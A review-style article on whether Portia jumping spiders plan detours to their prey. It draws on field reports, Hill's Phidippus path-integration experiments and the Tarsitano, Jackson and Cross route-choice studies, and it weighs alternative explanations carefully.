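# Detour planning and foresight in Portia jumping spiders

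## The spider and what would count as planning

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders (family Salticidae, or salticids) that hunt other spiders, often by a roundabout route. Most salticids stalk insects in the open, but *Portia* also climbs into other spiders' webs. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested whether *Portia*, whose brain would fit on the head of a pin, works out a route to its prey before it sets off.

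Wilcox and Jackson (2002), in a chapter of *The Cognitive Animal*, describe a *Portia* stalking a spider in its web on a rock face. The *Portia* moved faster and farther whenever a breeze ruffled the web, because the resident was then less able to detect an intruder. When it got close, it made a signal in the silk, and the resident rushed at it so aggressively that the *Portia* scrambled to the edge of the web. There it turned, looked over the scene and left, first heading away from the resident and around a large projection of rock, where it lost sight of the resident. About an hour later it was standing on a small overhang above the web. Animalwise's *Portia, Queen of Spiders* (2011) quotes the end of the account, in which the *Portia* anchored a silk line to the rock, lowered itself through the air without touching the web, swung in when level with the resident, and bit it.

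The spider may have seen from the edge of the web that the overhang would put it above its prey and gone there for that reason, but the observation also fits other explanations. The spider may have fled, wandered, and come upon the web again from above. It may have an inherited tendency to climb after a failed attack. Or it may have previously had success dropping onto a web from a ledge, since field observers seldom know a wild animal's past experience. Distinguishing between these explanations requires experiments and some care about what "planning" means.

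### The animal and its eyes

Xu, Peng and Li (2021), in *Four new species of the jumping spider genus Portia*, counted 17 named species and added four from China. The adults they measured were about 6 to 9.5 millimetres long. The genus lives in Africa, Asia and Australia. Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020), in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, a review of the laboratory work, report that most of what biologists know about its problem solving comes from five species: *P. africana* and *P. schultzi* from East Africa, *P. labiata* and *P. occidentalis* from Asia, and *P. fimbriata* from Australia. A result from one species may not hold for the others.

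*Portia* builds prey-catching webs, hunts away from webs, and raids the webs of other spiders. In all three settings it prefers spiders to insects as prey. On a raid it plucks and tenses the silk with its legs and palps (the short, leg-like appendages beside the mouth). A photograph in Jackson (1998) shows a young female catching the attention of a larger orb-weaving spider by flexing her legs on its web. The resident spider often responds to such vibrations as if a small insect had landed in the web. Biologists call this signalling aggressive mimicry.

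Hunting other spiders is dangerous because they are potential predators as well as potential prey (Jackson, 1992). Spitting spiders (family Scytodidae) are especially dangerous because they spit a sticky gum over both their prey and would-be attackers such as *Portia*. Cross and colleagues suggest that this risk may have favoured flexible methods of attack, suited to the spider that *Portia* is pursuing. The route experiments do not test this evolutionary hypothesis, but it helps explain the hunt on the rock face, where *Portia* had just failed to approach through the web and then dropped through the air, leaving the silk undisturbed.

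Salticids also have a plainer reason to take indirect paths. Many live among ground clutter, stems, branches and leaves (Tarsitano, 1999), where they can often see prey that they cannot reach by walking straight towards it.

A salticid sees distant prey with eight eyes, arranged in four pairs. The three smaller pairs, the secondary eyes, detect movement. De Agrò, Rößler and Shamble, in *Eye-specific detection and a multi-eye integration model of biological motion perception*, put the combined field of the secondary eyes at about 350 degrees. The two large forward-facing eyes, the principal eyes, see colour and fine detail in a field only about 5 degrees wide. When the secondary eyes detect something moving, the spider pivots to point the principal eyes at it. These figures are only a guide to *Portia*, because De Agrò and colleagues tested a different salticid, *Menemerus semilimbatus*, and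 note that visual fields vary considerably between species.

Within its narrow field of view, the spider sees remarkably well for its size. Human acuity is only about five to ten times better, according to Science News' *Jumping spiders’ remarkable senses capture a world beyond our perception*. Tarsitano and Jackson (1997) report in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes* that jumping spiders can identify a motionless mate, rival or predator from up to 30 body lengths away. For an adult *P. fimbriata*, which is 8 to 10 millimetres long, that is about a quarter of a metre.

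The experiments depend on this arrangement in two ways. First, a spider on a high platform cannot see the prey and the whole path to it at once, so it has to look at the scene piece by piece. Tarsitano and Jackson call this scanning. The spider stays in roughly one spot, pivots, and fixes its principal eyes on one object after another. Second, because the spider turns its whole body, an observer can record where it looks and for how long.

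When the spider turns its back on the prey during a detour, its principal eyes can no longer see the prey, which is why, according to Tarsitano (1992), detours bear on memory. But the secondary eyes have a 350-degree field of view, so the spider might still detect live prey whenever it moved. Experimenters avoid this problem by using a dead prey animal on a mount as a lure. Tarsitano and Jackson hung theirs on a human hair and jiggled it with a hidden magnetic coil only until the spider turned towards it.

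### Detour, representation, working memory, planning

A detour here means only an indirect path to a target. Cross and Jackson, in *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, deliberately use this minimal definition to avoid implying anything about cognition. Tarsitano and Jackson classify detours by the angle, measured at the starting platform, between the direction of the prey and the direction of the pole where the correct path begins. The detour is a forward route if the angle is under 90 degrees and a reversed route if it is over 90 degrees. On a reversed route, the spider must begin by moving away from its prey, as the *Portia* on the rock face did.

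In detour tests on larger animals, the experimenter typically puts food behind glass or wire mesh, and the dog, cat, turtle or octopus pushes at the barrier until it gives up and goes round. Success mostly shows that the animal can hold back an impulse to go straight ahead. The spiders in the *Portia* experiments face no such barrier. They lack a straight path to the prey, and few try to leap at it from the tower, so comparisons with vertebrate detour tests mean less than the shared name suggests.

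A representation is an internal state that stands in for something and guides behaviour when the animal is not sensing that thing. A spider that remembered only the rough direction of its prey would have one, because the definition does not require a mental picture.

Working memory is information that an animal holds for a short time and uses to guide what it does next. In the *Portia* experiments, that time ranges from 90 seconds, while a shutter hides the prey, to as much as 21 minutes, while the spider walks from one viewpoint to another. The hour that passed on the rock face is much longer than either.

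Planning is the selection of a course of action before acting, from information about where the available actions lead. Hector Geffner, a researcher in artificial intelligence, gives the idea an exact form. The simplest version in Geffner (2013), in *Computational Models of Planning*, has these parts:

- a finite set of states $S$, with a known starting state $s_0$ and a set of goal states $S_G$;
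- for each state $s$, a set $A(s)$ of actions that are possible there;
- a function $f(a,s)$, which gives the state that results from doing action $a$ in state $s$;
- a positive cost $c(a,s)$ for each action.

A plan is a sequence of actions $a_0, \ldots, a_n$ in which each action $a_i$ is possible in state $s_i$, each new state is $s_{i+1} = f(a_i, s_i)$, and the final state is in $S_G$. The best plan has the lowest total cost.

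Suppose a spider is on top of a tower and can see two walkways, one of which ends at a lure. The states are the places where it can stand, $s_0$ is the top of the tower, and the goal is the end of the walkway with the lure. The most important part of the model is the transition function $f$, which gives the place each move leads to. To plan in Geffner's sense, the spider must have information about where each walkway leads before it climbs down, and must use that information to choose where to go first. A spider that chooses a walkway and only then finds out where it leads has not planned, even if it reaches the lure.

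Put this way, the task is also very small. Geffner's general problem is hard because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, but a spider with two walkways has only two plans worth considering. It doesn't need to store the whole plan it picks. Cross and colleagues note that a spider that has found the right walkway only has to keep going to the end. The spider may therefore need to make only one choice in advance.

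### Three ways to arrive at a route

An animal can get to the right place without any of this. It may have inherited a response that happens to fit. Geffner's example from engineering is a robot programmed to back up when it gets too close to a wall. The drawback is that nobody can foresee every situation the robot will meet. An animal can also learn by trial and error, repeating whatever worked. Or it can use what it knows about the outcomes of actions to choose among them before trying any.

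The philosopher Daniel Dennett named a kind of creature for each. A Darwinian creature gets its solutions from natural selection, a Skinnerian creature learns them from the consequences of its past behaviour, and a Popperian creature tests possible actions internally before it acts. A fourth kind, the Gregorian creature, thinks with tools such as language, but Cross and colleagues do not claim that *Portia* does this. Geffner calls the corresponding approaches to action selection hardwired, learning-based and model-based, and notes that they closely match Dennett's creatures.

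On the rock face, a Darwinian, a Skinnerian and a Popperian *Portia* would all have looked the same to an observer. The Darwinian spider would have climbed because its kind instinctively climbs after a charge. The Skinnerian one would have climbed because using ledges had worked before. The Popperian one would have chosen the overhang while still at the edge of the web, because it was above the prey.

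The labels apply better to particular behaviours than to whole animals. *Portia* chooses its web signals largely by trial and error, repeating one that draws the right response and changing one that does not, but this is not evidence about how it chooses a path. Whether a behaviour is innate or learned also does not determine whether it involves planning. Geffner counts an agent that learns a model of its surroundings as model-based, because it still has to use the model to decide what to do. Cross and colleagues argue something similar about innate abilities, holding that *Portia*'s capacity to find a route is innate but the particular route it finds is not.

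Cross and Jackson adopt this scheme with one change. Where Geffner writes of a model, they prefer to say that a Popperian animal relies on an internal representation of the problem at hand. This standard can be much easier to meet, depending on how much of the problem the representation has to include. A spider that remembered only the direction of the prey would be relying on a representation, but it would have nothing that serves as $f$, because a remembered direction contains no information about where either walkway goes.

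### Why experimenters hide the prey

A simple procedure can produce a long detour. According to Tarsitano and Jackson, D. E. Hill, who studied salticids of the genus *Phidippus* in the 1970s, thought detouring required no great insight. On his account, a spider without a straight path to its prey heads for an object, a "secondary goal", that tends to bring it closer. If it looks again from there and repeats the step, it can cross a bush without comparing two complete paths. A reversed route is harder to explain this way because its first leg takes the spider farther from the prey, but chance and past experience remain possible explanations.

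The experimenters try to remove the alternatives one at a time. Robert Jackson, of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, is an author of most of the studies, which have similar designs. The spider first looks at the scene from a raised platform. When it comes down, it can no longer see the prey, so it cannot use the prey to steer or correct its course. Tarsitano and Jackson hung the lure 10 millimetres above the bottom of a dish with a 20-millimetre rim, so the spider could see the lure from the platform but not again until it had climbed a pole late in the route. Cross and Jackson put a 30-millimetre wall in front of the lures. In another design that Cross and colleagues describe, the experimenters removed the lures once the spider had left the tower. This is the strongest control, because it leaves no prey to see or smell. In all of these designs the spider can still see the poles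 and walkways, so it may not have to remember much.

Experiments must also control for smell and silk. *P. fimbriata* leaves chemical traces with the silk line it trails, so a spider could in principle follow an earlier spider's trail to the right pole. Tarsitano and Jackson wiped the apparatus with acetone between tests and sprayed their lures with adhesive to seal in any odour.

Each spider is tested only once, so it cannot have learned by trial and error which path leads to the prey. For the same reason, the spiders come from laboratory stock and have no experience of the apparatus. Cross and Jackson went further and used juveniles that had never encountered the prey species and had never had to take a detour in an apparatus or avoid water. But these juveniles had caught live spiders as food all their lives, and may have learned something general about getting to prey.

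The rule of one test per spider was also looser in the earlier work. When a spider stayed in its starting pit for half an hour, or left the platform without scanning, Tarsitano and Jackson aborted the test and tried the same spider again, up to four times a day for as many as four days. Some of their spiders could therefore have walked about on the apparatus before the test that counted. Cross and Jackson avoided this by not reusing a spider if a trial broke one of their criteria.

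Finally, in the two-path tests, the experimenters decide at random which path leads to the prey, so an inherited habit of turning left or heading for the nearer pole would be right only about as often as chance. Cross and colleagues conclude that a spider that succeeds under these conditions cannot be a Darwinian creature, since evolution could not have supplied the answer to a problem set minutes earlier. This argument rules out an inherited answer, but not an inherited procedure that takes the scene as its input, such as following the walkway by eye from the prey back to the ground and then going to wherever it ends. A spider with that procedure would pass all of these controls, and whether it would also be planning depends on what happens while it scans.

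## Detours in the field and along a single route

Robert Jackson and Stimson Wilcox came across *Portia*'s detours in Queensland while trying to record the signals it makes in other spiders' webs. Jackson recalls in *What is that Spider Thinking?* that a *Portia* would sometimes stop, look at a web, then turn and walk away. This happened especially with *Argiope appensa*, a spider that builds its orb web on tree trunks.

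### Out of sight and back above the web

*Portia* could easily walk from the bark straight into such a web, but the resident rarely gives it time to start signalling. *A. appensa* is extremely sensitive to anything foreign that touches its silk. If it is sure the intruder is an insect, it attacks. Otherwise it repeatedly flexes its legs, a defence called pumping, which shakes the web and drives or throws the *Portia* out.

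The two researchers eventually noticed where the departing spiders went. A *Portia* would climb the trunk towards *A. appensa*, stop, look around and go off in a different direction, perhaps to where it couldn't see the web at all. It crossed the neighbouring vegetation and later emerged above the web, for example on a vine. From there it dropped on its own silk line alongside the web without touching it, and when it was level with the resident, it swung in to kill it. The hunt on the rock face ended the same way. The Australian Museum's *Fringed Jumping Spider* describes another case, in which a *Portia* failed to reach an orb-weaver through its web, left, reappeared in the foliage above, came down on a silk line beside the web and killed the orb-weaver with a bite.

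Jackson and Wilcox (1993) formally reported these detours in *Observations in nature of detouring behaviour of Portia fimbriata*. According to Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), some were more than a metre long, and some first led away from the prey. A metre is at least 100 body lengths for an adult *P. fimbriata*, and about four times the greatest distance at which a jumping spider can identify a motionless animal.

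In the hunts on tree trunks, the spiders turned away before they entered the web. This fits poorly with two explanations for the hunt on the rock face, that the spider was fleeing and that it tends to climb after a failed attack. An inherited response to this prey would still fit. If the sight of *A. appensa* on a trunk makes *Portia* leave and climb through the nearby plants, *Portia* will sometimes come out above the web.

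A bigger problem is that detours are hard to count, because a *Portia* starting a detour looks at first just like one giving up. An observer can tell them apart only if the spider turns up above the web. To find out whether this happens more often than it would by wandering, someone would have to follow every spider that walked away, including those that never came back. It would also help to know how many nearby vines lead to a spot above the web, since a climbing spider in dense forest may have many ways of getting there. Jackson's popular account includes no such counts, and both individual hunts described above ended in a kill, the kind of hunt people remember and write down.

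*Portia*'s persistence also makes the hour-long absence on the rock face harder to interpret. The Australian Museum reports that one *Portia* signalled in a web for three days before the resident spider came to investigate. A spider that stays near one web for that long may come upon it again without remembering where it was.

In the wild, *Portia* reaches prey by paths on which it loses sight of them. It does this with a prey spider whose defences make the direct path a poor one. This gave the researchers reason to suspect planning, but field observation is much better at showing that a behaviour exists than at showing whether it is planned. Jackson writes that they realised *Portia* "might be making deliberate detours", and he relies on later laboratory work for evidence. He is similarly careful in *Eight-legged Tricksters* (Jackson, 1992), where he explains that he uses words like deception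 and trickery to describe what a predator's behaviour achieves and does not mean to imply cognition.

### A fly that disappears

By then, researchers had a way to study detours under controlled conditions. Hill (1979), in *Orientation by Jumping Spiders of the Genus Phidippus*, credits K. H. Heil with first appreciating the significance of detours, in a 1936 study of two European salticids. Most later researchers watched captive salticids on flat, horizontal surfaces, where the spiders went straight to their prey.

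*Phidippus* is well suited to the study of detours because it waits near the tops of plants in open fields and can reach most of what it sees from there only by an indirect path. Hill worked mainly with *P. pulcherrimus* from Florida. He glued a dead house fly to a long, thin hair, showed it to the spider, and usually took it away or dropped it out of view as soon as the spider had turned to face it. The spider often set off anyway, stopping partway to turn towards where the fly had been. In one sequence he photographed, a male turned away from the fly's position, walked to the stem of the plant, faced that position again from there, and then climbed to it.

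To study how the spiders chose a path, Hill joined four upright dowels with horizontal strips of green paper. The spider could see the fly, but the route to it crossed a connecting strip off to one side. He alternated between this layout and its mirror image. In each trial he recorded whether the spider turned to face the connecting strip before it moved, and which way it then ran.

Four spiders did 159 trials in total. They ran towards the connection in 150 of these, and in 145 they first made a distinct turn to face it. Two female *P. pulcherrimus* did both in all 81 of their trials. A female and a male *P. regius*, a larger species, ran the wrong way in 9 of their 78 trials. When the route was hard to see, the spiders generally made a long series of turns, presumably to search for it.

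Hill argues that familiarity with the apparatus cannot explain this result, because the correct side kept changing. This rules out a learned habit of turning one way, but each spider had about 40 trials, in which it could have learned to head for the connecting strip wherever it was. The later *Portia* experiments tested each spider only once, so they are much stronger evidence against learning. Hill also selected individuals that would chase the fly repeatedly and kept them hungry, but he reports that virtually all the *Phidippus* he observed, including those he rejected, could make a detour.

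Hill uses the term "secondary objective" for the part of the plant that the spider heads for, which the previous section called a secondary goal. In 2007 he suggested that salticids may also use third-order and possibly fourth-order objectives on longer and more complicated detours.

The spiders usually took the most direct path available. Hill finds this easier to explain by the few choices a plant offers than by considerable insight. A spider on a stem can go only up or down. Once it has chosen a leaf or branch to head for, it only needs to take whichever direction brings it closer.

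This explains how a spider reaches a secondary objective, but explains much less about how it chooses one. Hill describes the objective as part of a plant that "may provide access to the prey position". On his apparatus, the spider had to pick out the connecting strip by sight from a distance. Something about the strip or its position must have made it a better target than the other parts of the frame, but his experiment does not identify what.

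### Working out where the fly should be

Hill was much more exact about the turn towards the missing fly. Once a spider has moved, the fly is in a different direction, so the spider has to correct for its own movement instead of repeating its first turn. Keeping track of a location by adding up the distances and directions one has moved is called path integration.

In the simplest test, the spider stood on a horizontal bar inside a circular paper wall, with the fly about 25 centimetres away. When the spider turned to run along the bar, Hill dropped the fly out of sight, waited for the spider to stop and turn, and measured the angle between the bar and the direction it now faced. In 322 trials with one female, this angle was generally larger than the angle between the bar and the fly at the start, as expected for an animal moving closer to something off to one side.

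To test whether the spider was using something it could see in the room, Hill switched off the light as soon as another female began to run. He counted only the trials in which she finished her turn before he switched it on again. She was about as accurate as the spiders in the light and always turned to the correct side of the bar. In one trial she was getting ready to jump at the absent fly when the light came on.

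The calculation needs three quantities: the starting distance to the fly $D$, the angle $\theta$ between the fly and the spider's path, and the distance $S$ that the spider has run. The new distance $D_c$ and the new angle $\theta_c$ are then

$$D_c = \sqrt{D^2 - 2DS\cos\theta + S^2}, \qquad \theta_c = \sin^{-1}\left(\frac{D\sin\theta}{D_c}\right).$$

Take one of Hill's own settings, with the fly 13.6 centimetres away at 35 degrees to the bar, and suppose that the spider runs 6 centimetres. At the start, the fly is $13.6\cos 35° = 11.1$ centimetres ahead, measured along the bar, and $13.6\sin 35° = 7.8$ centimetres to the side. After the run it is only 5.1 centimetres ahead but still 7.8 centimetres to the side. The distance has fallen to 9.3 centimetres and the angle has grown to about 57 degrees. A spider that had remembered only the original 35 degrees would be off by about 22 degrees,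 which is well outside the 5 to 10 degrees of error that Hill estimated for his measurements. (If the spider runs more than 11.1 centimetres, the fly is behind it, and the correct angle is 180 degrees minus the one that the inverse sine gives.)

A simpler rule could produce some of the same behaviour. The correct second angle is always larger than the first, so a spider could turn a bit more than it did before, without tracking distance. Hill tested this by holding the first angle at 35 degrees and letting the length of the run vary. Under the simpler rule, the second turn should not depend on how far the spider has run. With the fly initially 13.6 centimetres away, the correct angle is 44 degrees after a run of 3 centimetres and 82 degrees after a run of 10. The spider's turns did increase with the distance it had run, so it was using some measure of its own movement.

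He also calculated the distance to the fly that each turn implied. If a spider runs 6 centimetres in the example above and then turns to 60 degrees, it is facing where a fly would be if it had started 12.3 centimetres away. For the fly at 13.6 centimetres, one female's turns implied an average distance of 12.8 centimetres. Her implied distances increased with the true distance up to a limit, which was between 10 and 20 centimetres depending on the individual.

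On a real plant, the spider also has to deal with height. Hill had spiders jump at a fly from a paper disc and pulled the fly away in mid-jump. The spiders swung on their safety lines, climbed back to the disc and immediately turned to the angle at which they had last seen the fly, probably using gravity as their reference. In another test, he rotated the bar by 90 degrees in a vertical plane during the run. The spider then turned in the direction given by gravity rather than the conflicting direction relative to the bar.

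A spider climbing a vertical stem cannot use gravity to tell compass direction, so Hill built an artificial plant with identical branches pointing four ways and turned it by 90 degrees while the spider was climbing. When a plain white cylinder surrounded the plant, the spiders faced the branch where the fly had been in 177 of 210 trials, although the branch now pointed in a different direction. In an open room they did so in 110 of 202 trials, and in 87 they faced the fly's original direction in the room. Outdoors in sunlight, 88 of 112 turns were towards the original direction. The spiders thus used the plant as a reference when they had nothing else, and relied more on the surroundings or shadows when these were available.

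The spiders could also combine horizontal and vertical corrections. On a path that took them sideways and above the fly's position, eight spiders made both corrections in 158 of 198 trials and neither in only 2. Hill concludes that the spiders behave as if they had "an integrated world view" of a fixed three-dimensional space in which they move. This is compatible with his more modest account of how they choose a path, because a *Phidippus* can remember well where its prey is and still choose its next step by a simple procedure.

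These were short pursuits by hand-picked spiders of another genus, with runs averaging about 4 to 13 centimetres on the bar and climbs often longer than 30 centimetres on the artificial plant. They do not show that *Portia* could keep track of a web during an hour's walk through vegetation, where any error on one stretch would carry over into the next. But they make memory of the prey's position a serious rival explanation for some of what *Portia* does in later experiments.

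### Walking away from the prey first

Hill's spiders also made detours when they were not hunting. In the field he watched a male *P. audax* take a long detour to a female it had seen 20 centimetres away, and a young *P. princeps* take one to a cluster of leaves, where it then made a silk sac to moult in. If salticids in general can navigate plants this way, *Portia*'s detours must have some further feature to require a different explanation.

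Earlier laboratory tests had used only forward routes, which Tarsitano and Jackson describe as simple and short. In 1994 they reported a test of a reversed route, in which *P. fimbriata* had only one path to the prey and had to begin by walking away from it. The spiders completed the detour, turning to face the prey again partway along. This confirmed under controlled conditions what Jackson and Wilcox had reported from Queensland. Tarsitano and Jackson also tested a second salticid species, as a first step towards finding out whether *Portia*'s unusual way of hunting had favoured this ability. They noted that answering this would require data from a wide range of species.

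Remembering where the prey is should, in principle, be no harder on a reversed route. Suppose the prey is 20 centimetres away at 120 degrees to the path, and the spider walks 10 centimetres. The same calculation puts the prey 26.5 centimetres away at 139 degrees. The prey is now more nearly behind the spider, but the spider needs no extra information to turn and face it.

A spider that always moved closer to its prey would never take the first step of this path. Neither would a spider that chose only secondary goals closer to the prey than its own position, which is roughly how Tarsitano and Jackson summarise Hill's account. The 1994 result is therefore evidence that neither procedure fully describes what *P. fimbriata* does.

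Hill's original wording is harder to refute. He says that the spider moves towards an immediate objective that may provide access to the prey, and this objective could be farther from the prey than the starting point. His account applies to a reversed route as long as the spider can recognise a useful way up when it sees one. The spider might trace the path by eye from the prey back to where the path begins, or it might head for any upright object that looks climbable.

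When only one path is available, a completed detour doesn't show that the spider knew where the path went, because a spider that gets down and explores until it finds something to climb will also eventually reach the prey. The turn partway along doesn't show this either. If the prey is visible or moving at that moment, the spider may just be reacting to it. If the prey is hidden and still, the turn shows that the spider remembers where the prey is, as Hill's spiders did, but not that it knew before setting out where the path led. Testing for that requires a second path that looks just as climbable but does not lead to the prey.

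## Choosing between routes after the prey is out of sight

In 1997 Tarsitano and Jackson published an experiment with a second path of this kind. They stood two bent aluminium rods on a wooden base one metre square, with a platform 25 centimetres high in the middle. Each rod formed a raised path to a plastic dish, and a lure hung over only one dish. From the platform, an adult female *P. fimbriata* could see the lure and both paths.

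### Two bent rods

To reach a dish, the spider had to climb a 15-centimetre pole, follow two horizontal rampways joined at a right angle, climb a second pole, cross a third rampway and climb down. After leaving the platform, it could not see the lure again until it was on the second pole. Tarsitano and Jackson counted the first pole a spider touched as its choice.

The researchers designed three layouts, built each one and its mirror image, and hung the lure at the end of one rod or the other, which gave 12 set-ups. The table shows the six kinds of correct route, each of which also had a mirror image. Each length is the sum of the route's segments, excluding the walk from the platform to the first pole.

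| Layout | Direction of the correct route | Does it start beyond the wrong pole? | Length of path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forward | No | 87 cm |
| 1 | Forward | Yes | 87 cm |
| 2 | Forward | No | 86 cm |
| 2 | Reversed | No | 114 cm |
| 3 | Reversed | No | 125 cm |
| 3 | Reversed | Yes | 140 cm |

The variety matters because a fixed rule might happen to suit one layout. A spider that kept walking towards where it last saw the lure would have trouble in the six set-ups with reversed routes. One that climbed the first pole it came to would be wrong in the four set-ups where the correct route began beyond the wrong pole. Half the correct routes ran clockwise from the lure and half anticlockwise, so always looking on the same side of the lure would not help either.

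For each of the six versions of the apparatus, Tarsitano and Jackson compared the choices of spiders that had seen the lure on rod A with those of spiders that had seen it on rod B. A preference for one rod, perhaps because its pole was closer, would have affected both groups equally, so a difference between the groups means that the position of the lure influenced the choice.

Tarsitano and Jackson found a significant difference in five of the six versions. The exception was one of the two mirror images of layout 2, in which very few spiders chose either pole when the lure was at the end of the reversed route. They attributed the missing effect to this small sample. That seems right, since the other mirror image had the same geometry and gave a significant result.

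The spiders could pick the correct route even when it was longer than the wrong one, led away from the lure at first, or began beyond the wrong pole. A spider that climbed down and explored until it found something to climb would not do this. The lure's position affected where the spider went on the ground, although it could see the lure only from the platform. Tarsitano and Jackson conclude that the spider must be able to see how the poles, rampways and dish connect, which is more than Hill thought *Phidippus* needed. Following the rod by eye from the lure to the ground would still be enough to choose the correct route.

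These results come from a minority of the 624 spiders tested. Even at the best time of day, fewer than half touched a pole. Most of the rest wandered around the base and then walked off. Spiders chose a pole most often in the early morning and late afternoon, when *P. fimbriata* is also most active in the wild. Between 11 a.m. and 3 p.m., only 5 of 64 did. Tarsitano and Jackson dropped these hours from the analysis after seeing the pattern, which is normally a reason for caution, but they report that including them doesn't change which results are significant.

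The share of spiders that chose a pole varied a lot between set-ups, but the share of correct choices did not vary detectably. Tarsitano and Jackson suggest that *P. fimbriata* attempts a detour only when it can make out the correct route with enough confidence. If so, harder routes would lead to fewer attempts but about the same accuracy, as they found. However, the small number of choices was split between 12 set-ups, which left little power to detect differences in accuracy, so the constant accuracy is weaker evidence than the varying number of attempts.

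Tarsitano and Jackson also looked for a pattern linking the type of route to the number of spiders that attempted it, and found none. They take this as a sign that the spider uses no simple decision rule. That conclusion goes too far, because the categories in the table describe the shape of the route as a person would draw it, and a spider could be following a simple rule about something else, such as where its eyes land while it is scanning. Tarsitano and Jackson themselves thought scanning was the better thing to study next.

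### Giving up on the wrong path

Tarsitano and Jackson also recorded where spiders abandoned their routes, either by turning back along the rod or by jumping off. Of the spiders that chose the correct pole, 44% reached the dish and attacked the lure, while 35% gave up before reaching the dish, at a fairly steady rate along the route. The other 21% reached the dish but did not attack, perhaps because a dead spider glued to cork was less convincing close up.

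Spiders on the wrong rod gave up more often than those on the correct one, and in a different place. Almost half of them stopped at the top of the first pole, nearly five times as many as at any other point.

Spiders that climbed the second pole could see from there that the dish was empty, which could explain why they quit. Tarsitano and Jackson therefore repeated the comparison using only the parts of the route from which no spider could see into either dish. Spiders on the wrong rod were still much more likely to give up ($\chi^2 = 47.95$ with one degree of freedom, $P < 0.001$).

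In Tarsitano and Jackson's 1994 experiment, the spiders almost always turned to face the lure when they reached the top of the first pole. Tarsitano and Jackson interpreted this as a check that the prey was still there. In the 1997 experiment, the spiders at the top of the pole had no lure to check, whichever rod they were on, and Tarsitano and Jackson say they do not know how the spiders decided.

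The spiders chose their own poles, which weakens the comparison. Those that chose the wrong one may have looked at the scene less carefully or been less interested in the prey. But less interested spiders should have dropped out all along the path, as the spiders that chose the correct pole did, and it is hard to see why so many would stop at the same point. Something about the view or the direction of the path from the top of the wrong pole seems not to have matched what they had seen from the platform. If so, a spider on its way to a pole remembers more than which pole to climb.

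### Fifteen species and a pan of water

Jackson and Fiona Cross, also at Canterbury, wanted to know whether other jumping spiders could do the same. According to National Geographic (2016), this was hard to test because other species ignored the walkways that *Portia* used. Most of the *P. fimbriata* that failed to choose a pole in 1997 had also wandered off. Cross and Jackson therefore stood the apparatus in a shallow pan of water, which these spiders avoid.

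*The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators* (Cross and Jackson, 2016) reports tests of 15 species from the Spartaeinae, the subfamily that includes *Portia* and many other spider-eaters. From a tower, each spider could see two boxes, one containing prey, that were too far away to reach by leaping. Two winding walkways led to the boxes from the platform around the tower, and in some trials the spider had to walk past the incorrect walkway to reach the correct one. All 15 species chose the correct walkway significantly more often.

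For the experiment in which the experimenters emptied the boxes once the spider had left the tower, the 2020 review by Cross and colleagues gives totals of 251 correct choices and 15 incorrect ones, a success rate of 94%. In 1997, the lure stayed in its dish.

It is unclear which spiders the totals cover. Cross and colleagues describe the whole experiment as if *Portia* were the only subject, so taken literally, the totals of 251 and 15 are for *Portia* alone. Yet the study they cite had 15 species, and they mention no separate total for the others. The 266 choices could also cover all 15 species, since that would be about 18 choices per species, and 14 correct out of 18 would be enough for a significant result. It is therefore safest to treat the figures as totals for the experiment as the review describes it, not as a success rate for *Portia* or for spartaeines in general.

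The list of species is slightly uncertain. In 2019, Cross and Jackson described the sample as another five species of *Portia* and nine species from other genera, which makes 14. The fifteenth may have been *P. fimbriata*, which they had just mentioned in connection with the earlier work.

Descriptions of the box without prey also conflict. In the main text of the 2020 review, it contained dead leaves about the same size as the lures. The review's caption to the drawing of the apparatus describes four pieces of green leaf, opposite four lures made from *Oecobius amboseli*, a small spider that *P. africana* often eats. A separate review of working memory, *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention from their last common ancestor*, describes the box as empty. Both experimenters helped write the 2020 review, so the box probably contained leaves of some kind.

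If the other box was empty, a spider could succeed by going wherever it had seen an object, but if that box held leaves, the spider had to tell prey from something else of the same size. Either way, it had to connect the prey's box to the start of a walkway, and then go there with nothing left in the box to guide it.

### Whether to take a detour at all

In the wild, *Portia* often seems to choose between a direct path and a detour that both lead to the prey. Cross and Jackson designed their 2019 experiment around this choice. They used 4-millimetre-long *P. africana* juveniles and again put a tower on a platform surrounded by water. Nine lures made from *O. amboseli* lay in a box on the far side of the water, behind a wall that hid them from a spider on the ground.

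A single walkway, about 32 centimetres long, led from the side of the platform round to the lures. To reach it, the spider first had to move away from the lures. In half of the trials, a causeway also bridged the water directly in front of the tower. A low wall at the back let the spider leave without getting wet. Some spiders saw nine pieces of dead brown leaf instead of the lures.

Cross and Jackson recorded which of these places the spider stepped onto first. The "front edge" in the table is the side of the platform nearest the lures, where the causeway began if there was one.

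| What the spider saw | Causeway | Front edge | Walkway | Exit wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prey | Present | 49 | 11 | 9 |
| Prey | Absent | 22 | 38 | 12 |
| Leaves | Present | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Leaves | Absent | 4 | 0 | 21 |

Of the spiders that saw prey and did not go to the exit wall, 38 of 60 took the walkway when there was no causeway, compared with 11 of 60 when there was one. None of the 49 spiders that saw leaves took the walkway. Most of these 49 left by the exit wall when there was no causeway. When there was a causeway, more of them used the front edge, apparently as another way off the apparatus. The comparison with leaves is convincing evidence that the spiders used the walkway to reach prey and were not just exploring.

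The effect of the causeway is harder to interpret. Cross and Jackson conclude that the spiders decided while they were on the tower. But the causeway stayed in place after the spider came down, and the tower stood only 10 millimetres from the front edge. A spider at the foot of the tower could have seen whether there was water or a dry path in front of it. It would then have needed only to remember the direction of the prey and, if it saw water, to look for another way across. There was also only one walkway, so the spider did not have to work out which of two paths led to the prey. The experiments with two paths are better evidence of a choice made in advance.

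Without a causeway, 38 spiders chose the walkway, but only 12 of them reached the other end within 45 minutes without doubling back. With a causeway present, 2 of the 11 spiders on the walkway did so. Cross and Jackson found no significant difference between these proportions and suggest that, after choosing, the spiders simply followed the walkway. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the 26 spiders that did not finish. Of the 49 spiders that chose the causeway, 41 crossed it. In 1997, 65% of the spiders on the correct rod reached the dish over much longer paths, although they were adults at least twice the size.

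Of the 72 spiders that saw prey, had no causeway and either chose a path or left by the exit wall, 38 (53%) started on the walkway and 17% reached the end. This low completion rate limits what we can conclude from the experiment about *Portia*'s hunting, but the 38 may still have planned a route and then lost interest.

### Barriers and impulses

Tarsitano and Jackson thought their spiders' detours were about as complex as those of vertebrates, but they hesitated to draw a close parallel because nobody had tested whether *Portia* could get round a barrier.

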